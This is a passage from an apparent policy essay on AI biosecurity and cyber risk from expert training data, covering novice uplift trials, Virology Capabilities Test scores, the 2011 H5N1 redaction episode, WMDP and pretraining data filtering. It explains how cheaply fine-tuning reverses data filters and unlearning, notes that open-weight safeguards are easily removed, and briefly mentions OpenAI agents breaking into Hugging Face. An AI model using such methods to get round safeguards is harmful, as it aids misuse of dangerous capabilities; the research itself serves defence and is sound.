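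Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why their study may underestimate the danger. Their dataset was fairly small, since collecting the data takes careful work by specialists. They gave the model only basic tools, and earlier research had found that more elaborate software, which helps a model keep track of its work and delegate parts of it, can improve results. They also suspect that many harmful capabilities "come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning", in which case further training on a large body of biological documents might increase them more than reinforcement learning does. But in their own comparison, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it first trained gpt-oss and had trained o4-mini on the full amount. Restoring the missing text might therefore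 add little, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

### Forty thousand explained reactions

Chemistry offers a harmless way to test whether explanations improve a model's skill. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the main products of chemical reactions from US patents. They gave Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the starting materials and recorded products of 40,000 reactions and had it explain each one. They then fine-tuned a small model on the explanations and products.

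The small model's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. Learning the answer format does not fully explain this gain, because when the researchers put a few examples in the untrained model's prompt, most of its answers had the right format but only 1% to 2% were correct. Further training on its own verified answers raised the small model's accuracy to 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored 57.4% on the same test without seeing the products, and Claude Opus 5 scored 78.7%.

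Each explanation came with the correct product, however, so the small model may have learned as much from the products as from the reasoning. On three types of reaction, it did much better than Kimi K3. The patent data often omits a key reagent for these reactions, and Kimi K3 on its own usually predicted no reaction. Given the recorded product, Kimi K3 could explain the reaction, and the small model learned from that. Aneesh and colleagues also note that older specialist programs predict products with high accuracy after training on reactions and products alone, so a program can evidently learn this task from enough answers without explanations.

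Writing explanations from known answers is a common approach in chemistry. *Solvent* (2026), a project on planning a synthesis backwards from the target molecule, prompts a model to write a polished lesson that adds chemical knowledge to each training example. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) has a model explain reactions whose outcomes it has been given, but instructs it to write as if predicting them, without hindsight. In all three projects a model wrote the explanations, so the results don't show whether a chemist's own account would teach more, for instance by including practical details that no patent or textbook records.

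### Adding knowledge and drawing it out

Two mathematics projects from 2025, LIMO and s1, suggested that worked solutions may not need to contain new knowledge to improve a model. Each fine-tuned a capable model on about a thousand problems with carefully reasoned solutions, and scores on difficult mathematics tests rose sharply. Because a thousand solutions cover only a small part of mathematics, the usual explanation is that the models had already learned the necessary mathematics in their original training, and the examples taught them to use it by working at length and checking their steps. Researchers call this eliciting a capability rather than adding one.

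The style of the training examples seems to matter. Aneesh and colleagues cite s1 for the finding that a model trained on long reasoning can become more accurate when told to think for longer. Their own chemistry model was trained on short explanations with little reconsideration. Telling it to think more made its answers longer but no more accurate. It also changed correct answers when simply told they were wrong. This got worse as its accuracy improved, and by the end of training, telling it that it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points.

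Repeated attempts offer a rough way to tell the two kinds of gain apart. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt from 5% to 40%. Given 50 attempts, the untrained model would find the answer at least once 92% of the time, so the training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. A model that lacks an essential fact might have a 0.01% chance per attempt, and 50 attempts would then succeed only 0.5% of the time. If training raises that model's chance to 40%, it has very probably taught the model something new.

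The chemistry study applied a similar test to the later stages of training, in which the small model learned from its own correct answers. The researchers took the model from before those stages, had it answer each question nine times and chose the most common answer. In eight of the ten larger classes of reaction, this matched or beat a single answer from the finished model. Most of the later gain therefore came from drawing out ability the model already had. The first stage looks more like it added knowledge, because the model could do almost nothing before it.

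The evidence from hacking contests is less clear. On the university-level test, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on Cyber-Zero sessions solved 7.7% of challenges in one attempt and 9.6% in two, while the untrained model solved 2.0% and 3.0%. The untrained model was still behind after five attempts, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't test more than five, so it is unknown whether it would eventually have caught up.

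Worked solutions can also get a model to the point where it can improve through reinforcement learning without them. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The untrained chemistry model almost never succeeded. After studying the explanations, it produced usable correct answers for 19,668 of the 40,000 training reactions, with eight attempts at each, and these were enough for it to keep improving. In hacking, He and colleagues describe a broad move from imitating human demonstrations towards rewards for captured flags, which can lead models to strategies that nobody has written down. Once a hacking model succeeds occasionally and a program can check its work, more write-ups may add little. Most laboratory questions in biology have no easy automatic check, so expert records may stay useful there for longer.

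### What this means for releasing data

If a dangerous skill depends on facts a model lacks, keeping those facts out of its training data also keeps the model from gaining the skill, at least until someone publishes them elsewhere. Withholding one set of worked solutions achieves less if the skill is already latent in an open-weight model, because training on another set, perhaps even a harmless one, might bring it out.

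Small leaks are also more serious if worked solutions can elicit abilities a model already has. A thousand solutions, the size of s1's set, fit easily on a memory stick. Bloomfield and colleagues want limits based on the amount of pathogen data, but similar limits on worked solutions would miss a set this small if they were designed for millions of measurements.

Training that only draws out skill a model already has can still be dangerous, depending on how easily a user can check the model's answers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional hacking challenges. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage this when searching open-source code on their own machines, but that so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use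 up scarce materials, so a model that gives the right advice 5% of the time is of little use. Training that raises that rate to 40% could matter a great deal, even if it teaches the model no new facts.

### An experiment to separate reasoning from facts

None of these experiments compares training on an expert's reasoning in a hazardous field with training on the same facts without the reasoning. Normann and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, but a model had written it. The OpenAI study used some expert-made biology data but mixed it with much other data. A researcher could make the missing comparison by training copies of one model on different versions of the same records. The table shows such versions for the failed PCR on pond water.

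| Training data | What the failed-PCR record would contain |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Final answers | The sample contains an inhibitor, so dilute it |
| Answers and facts | The same, plus the results of both controls and what an inhibitor does, as separate statements in random order |
| Expert's worked solution | The same facts, with the expert's reasons for ruling out each other cause |
| Model's worked solution | The same facts and answer, with reasons written by a model |

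If S is the score after training on each version, the contribution of the reasoning is:

R = S(expert's worked solution) − S(answers and facts)

The last two rows would show whether a human expert is necessary. The records should be similar in length and each copy should be trained for equally long, since otherwise a copy could do better just from reading more. Some test questions should depend on facts in the training records and others on facts that are not. If the reasoning helps equally with both, the model has learned a method. Allowing many attempts per question would help distinguish skill the model already had from skill the training added. The experiment should include both a weak and a strong model, because Qwen3 and gpt-oss responded so differently.

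The test would have to be large. OpenAI compared models with experts on a set of 52 TroubleshootingBench questions. On a test of that size, if two copies each answer about half the questions correctly and their results are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 19 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 questions. Comparing the copies question by question would lower that number, because questions that are hard for one copy tend to be hard for the other.

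A large developer could afford the training records. If each solution took two hours, a thousand of them would cost about $222,000 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. A team could begin with harmless laboratory problems, then repeat the experiment with hazardous ones in a trusted research environment. Because a successful experiment would produce a more dangerous model, the team would need to destroy the trained copies of the model afterwards and publish only the scores.

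If R were close to zero, a worked solution would be about as hazardous as the facts in it, and the argument that everything is already in the textbooks would be much stronger. If R were large, a reviewer could not clear a record just by finding each of its facts in a library.

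## Does a more capable model make a person more dangerous?

To judge whether a release would make anyone more dangerous, a data holder needs an estimate of human uplift as well as model uplift. For a released dataset, human uplift is:

U = P(success with the released data and models trained on it) − P(success with the best alternative)

This applies the marginal-risk test to one person's chance of success. The best alternative may be a textbook, a web search, a closed model that answers the question, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. As these improve, U changes even though the dataset stays the same.

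### The same dataset in four situations

Suppose a holder releases a large set of worked solutions to failed PCRs, and a beginner wants to get the pond-snail test working within a month. The figures in the table are invented.

| Models available to the beginner | Chance with the best alternative | Chance with the released data | Human uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak models | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
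| A strong closed model that answers freely | 38% | 40% | 2 points |
| The same closed model, but it refuses such questions | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| A strong open-weight model | 35% | 38% | 3 points |

In the second row, the strong model already explains most failures, so the solutions add little. In the third row, a strict safeguard blocks that help, so the beginner uses a weak open-weight model instead. Fine-tuning that model on the released solutions again adds 18 points.

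The safeguard makes the dataset more valuable to a misuser, but it still reduces the danger. The chance of success is 40% with neither restriction, 38% if only the data is withheld, 30% with only the safeguard, and 12% with both. Each restriction therefore lowers the chance much more when the other is in place. In the last row, neither lowers it much.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

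Few people have measured success in a laboratory, so developers often rely on test scores. One of the best-known tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which virologists helped to write and which has 322 questions on tacit knowledge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, virologists also reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developer used a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to read an image.

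Each question offers several statements, and the model or person must select all the true ones. A harmless question in this style might describe the student's blank gel and offer four statements: the reagents work, the sample contains an inhibitor, the primers are not attaching, and the pond has no snails. An answer would score only if it selected exactly the first two.

This format keeps scores low because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that questions on the VCT and similar tests have between four and ten statements. Random guessing succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in a thousand with ten. An expert with a 78% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the rest, would get a six-statement question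 right only about 22% of the time, which is close to the experts' actual average. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

The questions are confidential, likely in part to keep the test results accurate. Zhang and colleagues gave each test a code name to discourage cheating and had participants agree not to share the questions. Some participants still found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the team stopped using one of those tests early. Another reason is probably that releasing the questions would be hazardous. Even without explicitly dangerous content, a few hundred virology problems with experts' verdicts on every statement would be useful training data for troubleshooting.

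By late 2026 the best models scored far above the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives OpenAI's flagship model a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. In the six-statement example, a score of 61% would mean judging about 92% of statements correctly. The model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, so it probably did not succeed mainly by exploiting clues in the wording. Both scores were about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on two other biology tests.

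SecureBio obtained these scores from a variant without the classifiers that normally block biological requests, and it excluded any questions the model refused. An ordinary customer would therefore get less help than the scores suggest. More importantly, the VCT gives the model clear questions written by experts, while a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then carry out a good one. SecureBio, which helped create the VCT, acknowledged in *2025 in Review* that it is still unclear how such scores translate into real-world risk.

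### Two trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 measured what novices could do in biology with a language model's help. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a physical laboratory. In both studies, the comparison group could use the internet but not language models.

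| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 had a background in science or engineering |
| Models | Mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off | Mostly the same generation, with safeguards |
| Measure of success | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Correct answers across eight tests |
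| Internet only | 6.6% | about 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | over 17% |
| Estimated effect (95% interval) | 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task (0.7 to 2.6) | 4.2 times the odds of a correct answer (2.6 to 6.9) |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants were given goals but no instructions or training in techniques, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

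Four people with models and five without completed all three tasks. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, but with so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, where positive values favor models. The trial therefore found no sign of a large benefit but cannot rule out a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

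To get more out of the data, the team combined all five tasks in the study, including pipetting and measuring RNA, and estimated that beginners were 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task with models as with the internet. If a beginner had a 10% chance with the internet, this implies about a 14% chance with models, with an interval of 7% to 26%. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

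Other results also suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they took about six days less on average. When the team divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time, though the trial did not test this.

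Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 participants typically did one programming task each, either with or without models. Novices' accuracy was roughly three and a half times higher with models, rising from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

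| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the experts had at most 30. It also involved only ten novices. Still, the same novices scored much higher with models than without them, and the extra time doesn't explain the difference.

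The one exception among the eight tests matters most for expert data. In a long virology design task, people without models scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which is where a model would have helped. If so, one well-chosen document helped novices about as much as access to several leading models. But the participants were missing part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is only suggestive.

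### Why the results differ

Both studies used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model quality does not explain the gap. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it either, because the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is 2.6-fold, well below the 3.5-fold gain in accuracy on the computer tests.

The form of the task explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. In the computer study, participants could give a model the expert's question and copy its answer. Several models did better alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, the best model scored 60.5% on its own, while novices with models scored 42.2%. In the laboratory study, participants had to write their own questions, and an error at any stage could ruin days of work.

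Participants also had trouble recognising bad advice. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Those with access to models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's worry that a novice cannot tell a tool's mistakes from his own.

Some skills were easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model or other resource. During the study, people with models became less confident that the models were useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used models more were not more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Better training in how to use the models might have improved the group's results.

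In Hong and colleagues' study, more than half of the people with only the internet managed to keep cells alive, which counts against the idea that tacit knowledge is a firm barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, the sort of skill that Ouagrham-Gormley's biologists could not put into words. Video may already convey some of what a written record leaves out.

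The laboratory trial used models from a generation whose best model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, according to Zhang and colleagues. A score above the expert baseline, whether 40% or 61%, is therefore not enough to predict that a beginner will succeed in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues do not claim that their result is a worst case. Newer models make fewer errors, and people are getting better at using them. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which someone planning harm would have to obtain.

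Experts disagree about what this means for weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded from examples of models' advice that the models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The examples show that a model can give useful guidance, but the laboratory trial shows that a novice can lose much of the benefit of that guidance before completing the work.

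Developers have to choose safeguards before this question is settled, and they define their thresholds partly by human uplift. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests models refuse, summarises their ratings. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but did not reach its threshold for helping experts create new ones. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert level but not the critical level above it. All three companies applied extra protections, so a high rating can reflect caution as well as proof of uplift.

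### A trial that would test a dataset

Neither trial measured U for a release of expert data. Both compared models with the internet, but someone deciding on a release in late 2026 has to assume that a misuser already has a model. In a suitable trial, one group would use an open-weight model without safeguards. Another group would use the same model fine-tuned on the expert records, and could also read the records. The tasks could be harmless, such as getting the pond-snail test to work.

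Such a trial would have to be larger than Hong and colleagues' trial. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded, each group would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise, and about 515 to detect a 5-point rise. Using easier tasks or counting completed steps would require fewer people, but would measure something further from the final goal.

### How close open-weight models come in biology

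The choice of model for the comparison group matters a great deal. Guerra led a 2026 RAND study that tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In an interview, she described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of the leading models and said that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She gave no scores in the interview, so it is unclear how close the capabilities are.

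SecureBio puts the gap at about four months. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biological questions, so many users would not need to remove any safeguards. Those who did could retrain the model or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Nobody would be monitoring these users, either. CBS News points out that Anthropic could discover suspicious biological research partly because its models run on a closed system that it oversees.

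Biology in late 2026 therefore resembles the last row of the invented table more than the third. A strict safeguard on a closed model makes a released dataset more valuable for only a few months, until an open-weight model catches up. After that, the dataset adds little unless it records failures that a person couldn't explain using the models or the web.

A capable model without safeguards is only part of what an attacker would need. Guerra lists the steps as obtaining materials, designing and testing an agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that expert data raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 20% to 40%, and that an attacker who succeeds there has a 5% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance then rises from 1% to 2%. Both chances double, but U is 20 points for the laboratory work and one point for the whole attack.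 If the possible harm is a pandemic, one point may be far too much, especially if many people try. Guerra also asks whether a model might motivate someone to attempt harm. A formula for one person's chance of success omits this effect because it applies only to people who make an attempt.

### Why skill becomes action faster in cybersecurity

A correct answer on the VCT is advice that a person must still carry out, whereas a correct answer on a cybersecurity test can be a working attack. One such test, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and checks whether the model can develop a complete exploit. British and American government testers used it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

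A failed attempt at writing code also wastes much less time than a failed laboratory experiment. A program that does not work often produces an error message within seconds, and software can return that message to the model for another attempt. Someone testing code on his own computer can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon, so even a model that usually fails can be useful to him. Participants in the laboratory trial had 39 sessions for all of their work.

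The person may not need to understand the attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they carried out the steps themselves. A novice using a system like that needs little beyond the intent to attack and access to the model, and his chance of success approaches the model's own. This removes much of the gap seen in both biology trials between a model's score and a user's success.

Some of the gap remains because an attacker has to find a target that still has the flaw, avoid detection and get something of value from the break-in. Tests that supply the flaw and run in a sealed environment leave these steps out.

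Open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity than in biology, at least in the summer of 2026. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for the open-weight Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The comparison between fields is rough because the tests are so different. The wider the gap, the more skill the safeguards on closed models keep out of reach, and the more a misuser would gain from expert data that could close it. Such data doesn't always close the gap, as OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows.

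Biology may come to resemble cybersecurity. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, AI agents already let experts test many more designs on a computer than before. In some early projects, AI directs the experiments and people carry them out. If machines took over the laboratory work too, models could run experiments and learn from the results. An attacker with access to such a laboratory would not need the manual skills that most of Hong and colleagues' novices failed to acquire in eight weeks. Trials of people working by hand would therefore underestimate what such an attacker could do.

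## Does redaction work?

Redaction means removing the hazardous parts of a record or dataset before sharing the rest. If it worked, a laboratory could publish most of its expert data openly and avoid the cost of identity checks and research environments. To work, redaction has to stop outsiders from recovering the removed parts and leave enough for people to check a model's work.

### Four ways to redact the PCR record

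Suppose the remedy for an inhibited PCR were dangerous knowledge and the holder of the pond-water record wanted to hide it. The holder could redact the record in four ways.

| Kind of redaction | What the holder would publish | What a checker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting details inside the record | "The control worked, so the fault lies in the sample. The sample contains [deleted]. [Deleted] it and repeat." | The means to tell whether a model named the right cause and remedy |
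| Dropping the whole record | Other failed PCRs, none of them caused by an inhibitor | All practice with this kind of failure |
| Replacing the case with a harmless analogue | A bread dough that won't rise, although the yeast foams in warm water. Something in the dough, probably too much salt, is stopping the yeast. | The facts about PCR, and any assurance that skill with dough carries over to DNA |
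| Publishing results without methods | "An inhibitor blocked the pond sample. After treatment, the sample gave a band." | The evidence, so the checker has to take the verdict on trust |

Deleting details hides little from a specialist. Anyone who knows PCR could fill in both gaps in the first row, because the sentence before them rules out the reagents and the machine. Each step of a worked solution supports the next, so the holder would have to delete the evidence along with the answer, leaving a checker almost nothing to use. Deletion works better against beginners, who can't fill in the gaps.

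Dropping whole records is more thorough, but it distorts any test that uses the rest. Suppose a supervision method catches 90% of a model's errors on 900 harmless records and 50% on 100 hazardous ones. If errors are equally common in both groups, the method catches 86% overall, but someone with only the published records would measure 90% and wouldn't learn that it works worse on the hazardous ones.

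An analogue preserves the reasoning. The bread problem has a positive control and an inhibitor, and a model that attributes the failure to dead yeast makes the same mistake as one that attributes it to the primers. But the resemblance to the hazardous case that makes a close analogue useful to a checker may also help a model learn that case.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

The best-known attempt to publish results without methods involved two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus to spread among ferrets, the animals most often used to model human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had similar results. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function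 research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists had no precedent for withholding a publicly funded project's results after submission because of possible misuse.

The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key parts of both papers and give them only to researchers who needed to know (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board judged that the benefits of full publication did not justify the risk. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* lists the benefits the board considered, including treatments, vaccines and checking wild birds for dangerous mutations. Redaction would have hindered defenders who check birds, because they have to know which mutations to look for.

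The journals had no legal duty to comply, but they agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written plan for getting the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

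The plan to redact the papers failed within months. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization produced a letter in which 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts with more information on how easily the viruses spread. The board then reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full. Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May.

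Holtcamp reports that the board reversed its position because it had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and because it had found no way to administer the redaction. Ken Berns, a board member, told her that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

An agency would have had reason to decline, because it would have had to store the full papers, decide which applicants in dozens of countries were responsible scientists, answer them quickly in an outbreak and take the blame for any leak. US secrecy rules would not have solved the problem either. The biologist Ron Atlas pointed out that the United States can classify only its own research, and Holtcamp adds that controlling the spread of a manuscript is virtually impossible once someone has written it. In March 2012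 the White House therefore told agencies to look for dual-use risks when scientists propose their research.

Companies that commission expert data have some advantages over the journals. They can redact a record before any outsider sees it, and trusted research environments now let approved people use the full version. But the companies have far more to review. The board took from October to December to evaluate two papers, while an expert dataset may contain thousands of records.

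The board members became less worried after the scientists added information. This suggests that an outside reviewer who sees only the redacted version of a record could easily misjudge how dangerous the full version is.

### Questions beside the hazard

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to create a public test of dangerous knowledge that would not reveal that knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $50 each. At the time, developers kept most such tests private, and outside researchers had no shared way to compare methods of making models safer.

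Academics and consultants first described how an attacker might use a model. They then wrote questions about precursors to the hazardous knowledge, neighbouring topics and individual components of it. If the diagnosis of the pond sample were the secret, a question about what a positive control shows would be a precursor, one about why salt stops yeast would be a neighbour, and one about why people add known DNA to a sample would be a component.

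Next, experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team immediately excluded it. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two further experts checked every question in those fields. Lawyers then reviewed the set under US export controls.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test of whether the public questions track more hazardous knowledge. They report that models with lower scores on the public test were less capable of malicious use. They make no similar claim about high scores, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them.

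The screening produced a test that researchers could share publicly, but it was cruder than a set of worked solutions would have been. A multiple-choice question doesn't show whether a model can explain its answer, and the correct answer may be easy to guess. Later researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

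WMDP also served as a test for unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. The team's own method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. Other researchers have since found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore what unlearning removed. This made it more attractive to remove hazardous text before training.

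### Language models that never read the text

Data filtering, which removes text before training, is the second kind of redaction (dropping whole records) on a very large scale. In August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that removing information about weapons of mass destruction cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while the model kept its useful skills.

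The same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could undo the effects of such a filter. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

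A word list takes little compute but is crude. A PCR record about a dental infection might contain two listed words and be removed, even though its reasoning is the same as in the snail case. In a second version, a small model trained partly on expert-labelled documents rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage. It cleared nearly half of them, and only 4.96% of the documents in that stage were removed.

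Even a good filter's mistakes matter when the dataset is large. Suppose a holder has a million expert records, 10,000 of them hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The holder would withhold 19,800 harmless records and publish 500 hazardous ones. That is half as many as the thousand worked solutions that sharply raised a model's scores in mathematics.

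The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the WMDP biology test, which gives no answer options to compare, and showed no loss of unrelated skills. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the removed topics, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words), whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

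The filtered models could still use hazardous information they had never learned if it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Given the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

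This weakness matters less for text that anyone can find with a search engine and read directly. It matters more for unpublished expert records, because a beginner who obtained a leaked worked solution could ask a filtered model to explain it, without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model closed could use the same property to provide tiered access, by connecting the filtered model to a library of dual-use documents only when a trusted user is logged in.

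Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, made the strong claim in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. An attacker could therefore easily afford ten thousand steps of further training, even though that is a large number compared with what other safeguards withstand.

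### Biology models that learn it back

Specialised biology models provide more direct evidence of how easily knowledge returns after it is removed. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including people. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to find out whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge.

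In two trials, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the missing species' genome about as well as the harmless DNA in its original training data. Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When they left out a whole genus (a group of related species), 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about it by about 20% in one trial, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

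Removing one hazardous record may therefore achieve little if the holder publishes closely related ones. In the PCR example, removing the pond-water record but leaving in the dental one would have withheld almost no information, because both depend on the same test with added DNA.

Evo 2 retained some knowledge of human viruses despite the filtering. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, without fine-tuning Evo 2 itself. They could then predict the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as they could with a model trained on unfiltered data. However, both sets of predictions were weak. Their correlation with measured effects was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider far too low for reliable misuse.

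Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so those trials cannot show how much the filter originally removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem in October 2026 by training protein models with and without viral proteins in the data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

In the largest model, the filter lowered the average correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins essentially unchanged. The effect was larger in larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they grew. The exact figures are uncertain because one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss and the team trained each model only once.

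The filter was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance on viral proteins to the level of the unfiltered model. This took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore, so cost might become an obstacle for models much larger than these. Maiwald and colleagues stress that they measured performance on viral proteins, and that nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to harm.

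An attacker without the removed sequences could recover only part of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the filtered model on laboratory measurements of permitted, non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Together, these experiments suggest that an attacker who wants to undo a filter has two expenses:

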